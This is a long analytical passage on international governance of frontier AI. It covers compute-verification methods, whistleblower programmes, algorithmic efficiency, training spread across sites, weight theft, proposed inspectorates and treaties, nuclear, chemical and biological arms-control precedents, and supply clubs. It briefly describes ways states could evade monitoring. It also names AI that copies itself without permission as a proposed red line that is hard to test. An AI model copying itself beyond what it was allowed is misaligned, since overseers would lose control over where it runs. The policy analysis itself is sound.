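They were also hopeful about a simpler physical limit. Inspectors could let small groups of chips exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with anything outside the group. The slow connection would be enough for a chatbot's answers but not for the constant updates that chips exchange when they train a large model together. Inspectors would need access to the hardware but not to any code. As developers learn to train with less communication, however, inspectors will have to make the connection even slower, which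 could eventually interfere with permitted work.

Engineers are now testing parts of these designs. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot the company is building on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips, which uses network taps and repeats the declared work. The pilot is much smaller than the example, which has 180 racks. Another company, Lucid Computing, is running a test site with H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat the safeguards. That team controls the test plan and publishes its failures as well as its successes. Both companies develop these tools, so the independent attacks will be better evidence than their own descriptions.

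*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a system, still only a design, that would monitor the connection between a whole cluster and the outside world, avoiding the need to fit a device to every chip.

### Interviews and whistleblowers

A large secret training run needs engineers, technicians and managers, any of whom might reveal it. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews relatively simple, and they judge the programmes ready to use. People can disclose things that no sensor detects, such as a hidden building or an order to falsify records. They can also disclose trade secrets, so an agreement would have to restrict what inspectors may ask and what staff may report.

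It is hard to know how well whistleblower programmes and interviews would work. A whistleblower programme depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are, while interviews depend on how well those people lie. An authoritarian state could threaten their families. Both methods are also weaker at small sites, which employ fewer potential witnesses and are harder to monitor by satellite.

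The researchers may be easier to track than the technicians. Barnett (2026), also of MIRI, argues in *The Closing Window* that so few people can advance the most capable AI that a government would struggle to recruit them into a secret programme without anyone noticing. Regular interviews with them might therefore be useful, though they would be an extraordinary intrusion on scientists who had done nothing wrong.

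Intelligence agencies already recruit informants, intercept communications and break into computers, and they need no agreement to do so. But they may be unable to show other countries their evidence without exposing its source, and an accusation based on secret evidence is easy to deny.

### When the same ability takes less compute

Even a perfect count of compute may become less useful over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures this by placing models on a common scale of ability and looking for later models that match earlier ones with less compute. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year.

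At the slowest of those rates, a model that now needs 29,000 H100s for 100 days would need about 9,700 after one year and 1,100 after three. The site would fall below the 10-megawatt line within the first year. At the fastest rate, 500 chips would be enough after one year. The estimates are too far apart to say how long a fixed threshold would remain useful, but even at the slowest rate it would be useful for only a few years.

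The usual response is to lower the threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends letting regulators do this quickly, as the European Commission can under the AI Act, and using tests of what models can do to set the new level. Lowering the threshold keeps the rule aimed at the same abilities but also brings more and smaller sites under the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first, while monitoring known chips would become more expensive but still work. They also found that eight existing proposals focused more on chips already under control than on finding hidden ones.

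Barnett would go further and restrict research that makes general AI more efficient. Limiting compute alone probably wouldn't restrict this research enough, since *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) found that only very tight caps would dramatically slow such progress. A ban on research is also much harder to verify than a ban on large training runs, because researchers can come up with new ideas without using a data centre.

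Shavit gave a more modest defence of thresholds. The newest abilities, to which society has had least time to adapt, are likely to appear first in the largest training runs, and those runs will remain the easiest to detect. On this view, an agreement delays the spread of an ability rather than preventing it. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), written for RAND, uses an economic model to reach a compatible conclusion. Once someone has demonstrated an ability, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall, so more people have reason to acquire it. The delay is valuable if governments use it to prepare defences, but it isn't enough for a model that nobody should ever build.

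### Training spread over many sites

Developers could also avoid notice by dividing a training run among many small sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) calls this compute structuring, and warns that checks on cloud customers are not improving fast enough to counter it. Rahman, another MIRI researcher, modelled the problem and found that groups of sites too small to register could together exceed every existing or proposed threshold he examined. He extrapolated from much smaller experiments, and considers the precise results very uncertain at the largest scales.

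Rahman doubts that limiting or monitoring internet traffic would stop a training run scattered across many sites. He recommends tracking chips, because a scattered run is less efficient and so needs more of them. He would also require owners to register any group of chips with a lot of memory, even if its speed is below the limit, because memory restricts the size of the model each site can handle. Surprise inspections and rewards for whistleblowers would make a long operation at many sites riskier. With these measures, he thinks inspectors could detect scattered runs again.

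The reply is convincing if most chips are registered. If a million are not, as Koopmanschap and Barten's figures suggest, a training run spread across many sites is a good way to use them.

### Copied weights and models in use

Counting chips can't detect a stolen copy of a model, because the thief doesn't need to train it and a few chips can run a model that took tens of thousands to train. The weights of the largest openly published models take up about a terabyte, according to Barnett, which fits on a portable drive. If a state trains a forbidden model and later promises to delete it, its rival has no sure way to confirm that every copy is gone.

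Barnett concludes that an agreement has to prevent dangerous models from being trained. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a model's weights inside a closely monitored data centre, so that inspectors know where the model is being used. This could work for models that developers keep to themselves, but there is no comparable remedy for weights already published.

Another gap in the sample rule is that it covers only training. Developers can also improve a model's results by giving it more compute when it answers, for instance by letting it work on a problem longer. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that this can replace some training compute, so a model below the threshold may perform like one above it. A model that can do AI research might also find more efficient training methods without starting a large run.

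Barnett notes that if a dangerous result takes a lot of compute, the work may still have to happen in large data centres that inspectors already monitor. Inspectors would then need to know which model the chips were running, as well as whether the chips were training one. Secure areas on recent Nvidia chips might eventually let inspectors confirm, without receiving a copy of the model, that it is the one that passed an agreed safety test. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand a determined state, and the tests can't yet establish many of the properties that would matter for an agreement.

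## Proposed inspectorates and the arms treaties they copy

Somebody has to carry out the checks, decide what they show and act when a state cheats. Most proposals for AI give part of this job to a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, which inspects nuclear plants to verify that nobody diverts material to bombs. Other arms treaties handle inspection differently, and one has no inspectors.

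### Three proposals

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, did much to publicise the idea of an "IAEA for AI". It proposed an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict how widely developers deployed their models, but only for projects above a certain level of capability or computing power. Governments took up the idea three years later. The Finnish-Norwegian declaration of September 2026 asks UN members to explore an institution that would set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI crosses defined thresholds, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The Norwegian prime minister compared it to the IAEA, as Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports.

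A much stricter proposal comes from MIRI, whose researchers fear that superintelligence would kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a full draft treaty that could halt the development of more capable general AI for decades.

The third proposal, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, is a campaign that began at the UN in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, asking governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for. The campaign does not endorse a particular list of prohibitions.

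| | IAEA for AI | MIRI's draft treaty | Red lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What it forbids** | Left to the future authority | Training above 10²⁴ calculations, and research that makes general AI more capable | Left to negotiators; examples include AI that copies itself without permission |
| **Who inspects** | The authority | American and Chinese inspectors, and a technical body | National regulators, and a body modelled on the IAEA |
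| **Who votes** | Not specified | The United States and China, by consensus | Not specified |
| **What happens to a violator** | Not specified | Closer monitoring, loss of chips, sanctions or, as a last resort, military attack | National penalties for companies; nothing specified for states |

Only the MIRI draft answers all four questions, so it is the easiest to criticise. Its ceiling of 10²⁴ calculations is a tenth of the EU's threshold and about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Existing models above the ceiling could stay in use, but developers could not retrain them heavily. A developer would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors for any new training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations.

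Owners would have 120 days to move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s to a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Smaller clusters could stay where they are. At the speed assumed in the last section, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the ceiling.

The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could later admit other states. Either could veto the technical body's decisions, and together they could amend the treaty for everyone. If a state had credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence, it could sabotage or bomb the data centres involved, and the other parties would promise not to retaliate. This would apply to states outside the treaty too. Before leaving, a state would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters.

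### The Baruch Plan

The United States proposed the first nuclear inspectorate in June 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. Its delegate to a new UN commission, Bernard Baruch, suggested that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mining. Punishment for violators would be certain, and no permanent member of the UN Security Council could veto it. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

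The Soviet Union wanted the reverse order, with a ban and the destruction of existing bombs before any controls. Under Baruch's plan it would have had to admit inspectors and abandon its own bomb programme while the Americans still had theirs. It would also have lost its veto in an organisation where the United States could count on most of the votes. The commission approved the plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not work without Soviet consent.

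Historians disagree about whether either government meant its offer seriously, but the dispute over the order of steps was real. It could easily recur with AI, because the leading state doesn't want to give up its advantage until inspections work, and a state that is behind doesn't want to admit inspectors until the leader has given that advantage up.

### The nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, avoided this dispute by letting the five states that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them. The other members promised never to acquire any and to accept IAEA inspections. In return, they gained access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five promised to negotiate disarmament in good faith. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the treaty in 1967 because neither wanted more nuclear-armed states.

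IAEA inspectors work rather like auditors. Plant operators declare how much nuclear material they have, and the inspectors weigh it, take samples and install seals and cameras. They aim to notice quickly if about 8 kilograms of plutonium is missing, roughly enough for a bomb.

This system failed badly in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a large secret weapons programme, part of it at a site they had visited regularly. They had checked only the material that Iraq declared. West Germany and Japan, which worried about industrial espionage, had helped secure rules that normally confined inspectors to agreed points in declared plants. In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors look for undeclared material and visit more places at short notice. The protocol is voluntary, and more than 140 states have accepted it.

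In North Korea, inspectors did find signs of cheating. Samples they took in 1992 suggested the country had produced more plutonium than it admitted, and intelligence from member states pointed to hidden waste sites. North Korea refused a special inspection. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its programme in exchange for fuel and reactors, but the deal collapsed. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting sanctions did not stop it.

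President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine do, including India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT. The treaty probably helped keep the number down, but allies such as West Germany and South Korea also had American protection, and the United States pressed several governments to abandon their programmes.

### Germ weapons without inspectors

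The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans states from making or keeping germs and toxins that have no peaceful purpose. It has no inspectorate. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the Security Council, where the accused state may have a veto.

The Soviet Union helped write the convention and then secretly built the largest germ weapons programme in history, much of it inside a supposedly civilian drug organisation. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. A scientist who defected in 1989 revealed the scale of the programme, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted its existence in 1992.

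From 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to laboratories and factories. The United States rejected it in July 2001, and the talks collapsed. American officials argued that the visits would fail to detect violations and would expose biodefence research and drug companies' trade secrets. The first objection was reasonable, because a weapons programme can grow a dangerous stock from a tiny sample and destroy it before inspectors arrive. A visit that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence of compliance.

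### Chemical weapons and Syria

Nearly every state belongs to the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. Members must destroy their chemical weapons under inspection by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and admit its inspectors to chemical plants.

Drug companies fought such inspections, but the chemical industry's trade associations advised the negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and some chemical companies hosted trial inspections. The rules let a plant cover equipment and documents unrelated to the convention. The convention also restricts trade in certain chemicals with states that stay out, so American companies urged the Senate to approve it for fear of losing exports.

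By 2023, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cites this as evidence that such agreements can work, but the total excludes any weapons that states did not declare.

In August 2013, a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. The United States threatened air strikes, and Russia helped to arrange a deal under which Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The Syrian air force still went on to use sarin and chlorine, according to international investigators. Russia vetoed an extension of one investigation in 2017, and members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) did not suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021. After the Syrian government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said that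 more than 100 further sites might have been involved in chemical weapons work.

### What separated success from failure

Five conditions seem to explain much of this record.

| | Something to count | Industry consent | Great-power agreement | Reward for restraint | Response to cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Baruch Plan** | Uranium and plants | Never tested | No | American disarmament, later | Punishment without vetoes, never tried |
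| **Nuclear treaty** | Nuclear material | Yes, with narrow inspections | Yes | Civilian technology | Sanctions, with mixed results |
| **Biological treaty** | Very little | No | On a ban, not on inspections | Little | Complaint to the Security Council |
| **Chemical treaty** | Stocks and plants | Yes | Yes, until Syria | Trade in chemicals | Slow, because Russia protected Syria |

Four cases can't show how much each condition matters, especially as some of the conditions depend on each other. The most useful comparison is between the chemical convention and the biological protocol, because many of the same governments discussed both in the 1990s. Inspectors can count shells and check a chemical plant without learning much about its most valuable processes, but at a drug company, the microbes and production methods they need to examine may be the trade secret. The chemical industry therefore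 consented to inspections partly because inspectors had things to count that revealed few trade secrets.

The Baruch Plan failed even though inspectors would have had plenty to count, so having something visible to inspect isn't enough without agreement between the great powers. They have also agreed most easily when they had little to give up. Chemical weapons add little to the strength of an army that has nuclear ones, and the United States had already given up germ weapons on its own in 1969. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five recognised nuclear powers keep the weapon they valued most. No great power gave up something it considered decisive under any of these treaties, but the MIRI draft would require two of them to do so.

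### The AI proposals by the same conditions

Inspectors could count chips under the MIRI draft, but its limit on training compute is so low that about 300 H100s could exceed it in 100 days while drawing only 0.3 megawatts. Satellites would be unlikely to find such a site, so inspectors would depend on chip tracking and informants. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous and training methods may keep improving. A higher limit would be easier to enforce but would permit more capable models.

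An IAEA for AI could count chips too if its threshold were set in computing power. Red lines on behaviour are harder to check. Inspectors would have to test whether a model can copy itself without permission, and a model that fails to copy itself in a test might still succeed elsewhere. A rule against letting AI launch nuclear weapons would be even harder to check, since inspectors would need access to some of a state's best-protected systems.

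AI companies also accept some proposals more readily than others. Leading developers already let the American and British governments test their models, and OpenAI's leaders suggested an inspectorate. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, signed the call for red lines, as did the Chinese developer Z.ai. But red lines are easy to support while they remain undefined, and the two men's signatures don't commit their companies.

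The MIRI draft treaty would probably meet strong resistance because it would forbid AI developers to train better general models and chip designers to design better AI chips. Under the chemical convention, most chemical companies had to do little more than file paperwork and accept inspection visits. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets.

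The great powers have not agreed to any of the three proposals. The leaders of the United States and China were not among the 22 who backed the Finnish-Norwegian declaration at its launch, and Trump said in Shenzhen that he rejected global regulation. Finnish President Stubb would prefer a body within the UN but wants to leave its form open so that nobody rejects it just for that reason, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. Scher and colleagues say the political will for their treaty does not yet exist and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

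The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* responds to the absence of great powers by noting that smaller states and campaigners produced binding treaties on landmines in 1997 and on nuclear weapons in 2017 without them. But no nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty, so it has not removed any warheads. A similar AI treaty would bind few of the companies that train frontier models unless its members used their markets as leverage. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, proposes such leverage by making access to global markets depend on whether a country's own rules pass an international audit.

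In return for restraint, the MIRI draft would let members keep using existing AI and own large clusters of AI chips under supervision, while non-members would lose access to the chips. This resembles the bargain in the NPT, except that the limits would apply to every member. But the United States would give up its lead, China would give up its chance to overtake, and everyone else would accept rules that those two could change. The Finnish-Norwegian declaration offers smaller states access to scientific expertise and help with testing, which might attract Kenya but gives the United States and China little reason to join.

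The MIRI draft responds to suspected cheating with surprise inspections, an idea it takes from the chemical convention, but only if the Executive Council agrees by consensus. This is a serious flaw, because China or the United States could block an inspection on its own territory. Under the chemical convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of a 41-member council vote to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that decision. Even so, no member requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

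Scher and colleagues expect the two powers to rely partly on their own intelligence agencies, and either could act alone if it had credible evidence. But the attacks they cite as precedents were on Iraq and Iran, which had no nuclear weapons. Bombing a data centre in China or the United States could start a nuclear war, so the threat of attack would be most believable against the states least able to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues also mention an option they left out of the draft, in which each power would install switches in the other's clusters that could shut them down permanently. That would avoid air strikes, but each government would have to give its rival control over much of its economy, and a hacker might find the switches.

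### Does the nuclear comparison mislead?

Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's diplomatic academy, considers an AI counterpart to the IAEA unlikely because the technology's spread is hard to control, according to Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026). Unlike uranium, a model's weights can be copied. Physicists know roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs, whereas Scher and colleagues call their own thresholds guesses. The IAEA took 40 years to adopt the Additional Protocol, while AI developers release new models every few months.

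*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the debate, reports that the idea of an IAEA for AI has met considerable criticism. It suggests that a patchwork of overlapping institutions may emerge instead.

The best argument for copying the IAEA holds even if AI is nothing like uranium. Accascina (2026), in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, wants to copy the agency's practice of putting technical staff where the dangerous work happens. Countries without nuclear programmes benefit from inspections they could never carry out themselves. Britain and the United States already test frontier models before release, and he asks why the other 191 UN members should not have the same assurance. This is a good argument for inspecting developers and large training runs, but it is much weaker for model weights that someone has already published or stolen.

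The comparison with the IAEA is more misleading about the agency's powers. The IAEA can report a violation to the Security Council, but it cannot punish one. It also has no right to inspect the weapons programmes of the five recognised nuclear powers, which admit inspectors only to civilian sites that they choose to offer. If an AI agency gave the leading AI powers the same exemption, it could inspect Finland and Norway, which train no frontier models, but would need permission to enter a laboratory in California or Beijing.

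## Proposals for shared science, joint research and supply clubs

An inspectorate can work only if states let foreigners into their laboratories. Researchers have also proposed international bodies that would ask states for less, such as a share of a research budget or a change in trade law. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) collects 49 proposals for new AI bodies and sorts them into seven types. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) works out four designs in more detail: a panel to assess the science, an organisation to set standards, a joint safety laboratory and a partnership to spread access. Several of the researchers behind this second paper worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, but they openly discuss what could go wrong with each design.

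### A panel to agree on the danger

In the race models, a country that takes the danger lightly can wreck an agreement that a more worried country wants. A scientific panel might bring the two countries' estimates of the danger closer together. The usual model for such a panel is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN bodies set up in 1988. Its scientists review published research but do no new research for the panel. Government delegates then approve a summary line by line, and can change the wording as long as it doesn't contradict the scientists' full report. According to Ho and colleagues, 234 scientists from 66 countries wrote one recent IPCC report, drawing on 14,000 papers.

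A government that has approved a finding word by word can't easily deny it later. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, helped states prepare the climate convention they signed two years later, and few governments now dispute that people are warming the planet. But yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by more than 60 percent between 1990 and 2023. Governments agreed about the danger, but each preferred that others bear the cost of reducing it. A panel is therefore more useful in a stag hunt, where states will cooperate if they trust others to do the same, than in a prisoner's dilemma.

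An AI panel would also have less research and evidence to draw on than the IPCC. Maas and Villalobos cite the objection that almost two decades of international assessments preceded the IPCC, whereas research on the risks of advanced AI is young and disputed. Ho and colleagues worry that experts nominated by governments would have no established discipline to protect them from political pressure. AI companies also hold much of the evidence about their own models, whereas climate scientists can measure the atmosphere themselves.

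Speed is another problem. The IPCC takes five to seven years to complete a full assessment. Maas and Villalobos describe a proposal for an AI panel that would report every three years and publish quick special reports in between, but a frontier model is out of date in much less than three years. Ho and colleagues think less formal advisory groups might keep up better. However, these groups' findings would carry less weight because no government would have approved them. The UN has now set up its own scientific panel on AI.

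### A CERN for AI

Twelve European states founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, by treaty in 1954. None of them alone could match American or Soviet physics. The Science|Business opinion article *The European Commission is playing with words* credits the binding treaty with making real collaboration possible. CERN's scientists invented the World Wide Web and in 2012 discovered the Higgs boson, a particle physicists had sought for decades.

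CERN's founding treaty rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results. Governments could accept this because sharing discoveries in particle physics, such as the Higgs boson, did not make them less secure. A laboratory for frontier AI could not publish everything so freely.

People mean very different things by a "CERN for AI". According to a comment on the LessWrong post *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, the Simon Institute found 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that used the label. Some would test models for safety, some would build them, and some would mainly give Europe more computing power.

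**A safety laboratory** is the easiest kind of joint research project for rivals to share. Ho and colleagues propose one with its own compute, where leading researchers would study how to make AI reliable and harder to misuse. The researchers would need access to companies' models, as Chatham House also points out, and someone with deep access could copy a model or learn how to build it.

Ho and colleagues suggest giving researchers at a joint safety laboratory the level of access to AI models that their task requires. Researchers who test what a model can do may need only the access customers have. Those who study its inner workings need the weights, but an older model may be good enough. American and Chinese scientists could then study last year's model together while both countries kept their newest ones secret. The laboratory might also draw safety researchers away from the companies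 that most need them, so Ho and colleagues suggest letting people hold posts at both. However, the laboratory would not limit what anyone builds, and in some models of AI races, modest safety gains can lead states to take risks they used to avoid.

**A public competitor** would build frontier models itself. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen announced €200 billion of investment in AI and said that Europe wanted to replicate CERN's success. Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’* noted that Switzerland, which hosts CERN, might be left out because it isn't in the EU. *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, estimated that a laboratory would need about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips to compete with the leading companies by 2026. Each superchip contains two of the chips in the earlier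 calculations, so at the speeds assumed there, the laboratory could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in just over three days.

In *Building CERN for AI*, the same think tank proposes that European countries and trusted partners such as Britain and Canada control the laboratory. Whatever its effect on Europe's economy, the laboratory would add a competitor to the race, which raises the danger in most of the race models. Support for the idea has also weakened. In a 2026 comment published by Silicon Continent, a co-author of one "CERN for AI" report said they no longer favoured a publicly funded effort to compete directly at the frontier.

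**A single world laboratory** would do all frontier training in one shared facility under a design described in the Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024). A separate agency would monitor compliance, and only countries that made a verifiable commitment to safe practices could accumulate large amounts of compute. This would end the race if it worked, but it has the same weakness as the Baruch Plan, because the United States and China would have to give up their own programmes first.

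At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if all the other big AI companies agreed to one. He answered "I think so" and said he had always hoped developers would collaborate scientifically as AGI approached, according to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). His answer assumed that the others had already agreed. A joint laboratory could carry out such an agreement, but it is hard to see how it would bring one about.

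### Certifying regulators instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes regulating civilian AI the way states regulate airlines. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets minimum safety standards and audits each country's aviation regulator. ICAO can't punish countries that fall short, but the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can restrict airlines from countries whose oversight it finds inadequate. China and the EU have related rules.

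This threat can lead a country to change its laws. In May 2021 the FAA lowered its rating of Mexico's aviation regulator, which stopped Mexican airlines from adding flights to the United States. Mexico reformed its aviation law, and the FAA restored the rating in September 2023.

For AI, Trager and colleagues propose the following steps:

1. States create an International AI Organization, which agrees on minimum standards with national regulators. It might, for example, require countries to license any training run above 10²⁴ calculations.
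2. The organisation checks whether each country has adopted the standards and can enforce them. It certifies countries and leaves the companies to their own regulators.
3. Certified countries refuse imports that contain or depend on AI from uncertified ones. They may also refuse to sell them AI chips.
4. To stay certified, a country must write these trade restrictions into its own law.

The last step is meant to keep states from leaving the punishing to others, a common problem with sanctions. Punishment is automatic, and a government has to act to stop it. Trager and colleagues cite research finding that most treaties failed to achieve their aims, but those enforced through trade or finance did better. They admit that if a large market left, others might follow.

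Certification also exposes fewer secrets than inspection. American and Chinese regulators would each examine their own country's laboratories, so neither country would have to admit its rival's inspectors. But each would have to trust the other's regulator, which even friendly countries have found difficult. The FAA let Boeing do much of the safety certification of its own 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. China and many other countries grounded the plane before the FAA did. A regulator that wanted its national champion to win a race could be even more lenient.

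Another weakness is that the sanction works best on small countries. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and is another of Trager and colleagues' models, publishes lists of countries with weak controls. Banks are wary of listed countries, so governments work hard to get off the lists. In 2016 FATF's evaluators found that the United States did not comply with the standard on identifying who really owns companies, yet FATF has never listed it. The problem would be worse for an AI organisation. If the United States refused certification, the other members would have to block goods made with American AI, which might soon include most of what they buy.

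Software is also harder to stop at the border than an aircraft, as Trager and colleagues acknowledge. Their scheme deliberately leaves out AI that states build for their armed forces or intelligence services, because they expect military arms control to take much longer. A state could therefore keep its certificate and move a forbidden training run to its defence ministry. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) excludes defence for a different reason. Governments often don't publish their defence rules, so outsiders can't tell whether a rule is secret or doesn't exist.

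### Clubs that control supplies

A supply club is a group of states that agree on what to withhold from others. The United States and its allies ran the best-known one, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), from 1950 to 1994. CoCom, which had 17 members by the end, kept common lists of goods that could strengthen communist armies, and any member could veto an exception.

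CoCom had no treaty and relied on members to police their own companies. In 1987 it emerged that a Japanese and a Norwegian firm had sold the Soviet Union equipment suited to making quieter submarine propellers. Soviet computers stayed years behind American ones, but historians can't easily separate the effect of export controls from that of the Soviet economy's failings.

The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom in 1996 and took in Russia, though not China. Its 42 members agree by consensus on lists of arms and dual-use goods, but each government decides for itself what to sell. A member can make a sale that another has refused as long as it reports it, whereas some other export clubs forbid such sales. CoCom could be much stricter because its target, the Soviet bloc, was not a member. Since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the need for consensus has made Wassenaar's lists harder to update,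 and in 2024 the United States and several partners introduced matching controls on quantum computers and advanced chip technology outside the arrangement.

Pax Silica, which the United States launched in December 2025, is closer to CoCom in its membership. On 15 November 2026 the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. According to the text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), they promised to protect the technologies and infrastructure that AI supply chains depend on, including software, ports and energy systems. WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026) reports that they proposed five working groups and that officials discussed what these could deliver within six months. Taiwan, home of TSMC, and the Netherlands, home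 of ASML, did not sign.

Clubs like this are easier to form than a global agreement because the members already trust each other more than they trust the outsider, and because the restrictions fall mainly on non-members. Members also get benefits of their own. Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* lists less dependence on outside suppliers and protection against leaks among Israel's aims.

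For the same reasons, outsiders can easily see the club as an attempt to contain them. The State Department said at the launch that Pax Silica was not meant to isolate any country, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), and the declaration doesn't name China. But it refers to "hostile actors", and the United States tightened its controls on Chinese access to chips at almost the same time. China's foreign ministry objected to closed and exclusive groupings. Ho and colleagues expected this trade-off, in which clubs decide more easily but may find it harder to bring in other countries later.

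The Financial Action Task Force shows that a club can grow. The G7, a group of rich democracies, founded it in 1989, and China joined in 2007 after strengthening its anti-money-laundering law. China knew what it had to do to get in, but the San Francisco Declaration includes no standard that an outsider could meet to join.

Pax Silica also sets no limits on its members' own AI. A club that controls chips could make safety rules a condition of supply, but so far Pax Silica has leaned towards lighter regulation. When India joined in February 2026, it and the United States committed to "pro-innovation" regulation. The announcement in News India Times' *United States and India sign Pax Silica Declaration* (2026) contrasted this with "restrictive, fear-based regulatory regimes".

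### Sharing the benefits

States without frontier companies object that limits can freeze their position. Under MIRI's draft treaty, for example, a country that had no models above the ceiling could never build one. Similarly, India has refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because it considers the division between recognised nuclear powers and everyone else discriminatory.

One answer is to give these states access to AI if they accept limits. Ho and colleagues propose a partnership that would buy or develop advanced AI and supply it to countries that the market serves badly. It could adapt models to neglected languages and help pay for training and infrastructure. More speculatively, countries might have to accept stricter regulation or restrict military AI to join.

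Their model is Gavi, a partnership of governments, companies and charities that buys vaccines in bulk for poor countries. Since 2000 it has helped vaccinate more than a billion children. It did less well when rich countries wanted the same doses. COVAX, the scheme for sharing Covid-19 vaccines that Gavi helped run, aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 and delivered fewer than half, partly because rich countries bought up early supplies and India halted exports. Frontier AI could be just as scarce if the leading companies need their chips for paying customers.

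AI is also more dangerous to share than a vaccine. If the partnership handed over a model's weights, the recipient could use them for cyberattacks. If it offered access over the internet instead, it could block harmful uses, but recipients would depend on a supplier that could cut them off. A government worried about being denied access may not see this as much of an improvement. Guaranteed supply contracts with several providers in different countries would help, though no contract would fully protect a country from an American export ban.

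Access may also be less useful than it seems. Ho and colleagues doubt that the partnership would be the best way to help poor countries, which may need electricity, internet connections and trained staff before a better model makes much difference. Providing these is safe, and a country keeps them even if the agreement collapses.

### Could middle powers go first?

Trager and colleagues suggest that a few states could start a certification scheme and admit others over time. They think a smaller scheme might even make a broad agreement easier, because holdouts would know the others could go ahead without them. The idea appeals to middle powers such as Canada or South Korea, which have money, expertise and sizeable markets but don't lead in AI.

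In 1998 Canada and Norway issued a declaration that grew into a network of 11 committed states. Maas and Villalobos cite this as an encouraging precedent and credit the network with helping to bring about the ban on landmines and the International Criminal Court. The credit is partly misplaced, since states had signed the landmine treaty in December 1997, before the declaration, though Canada and Norway had both pushed hard for the treaty. The United States, Russia and China never joined it.

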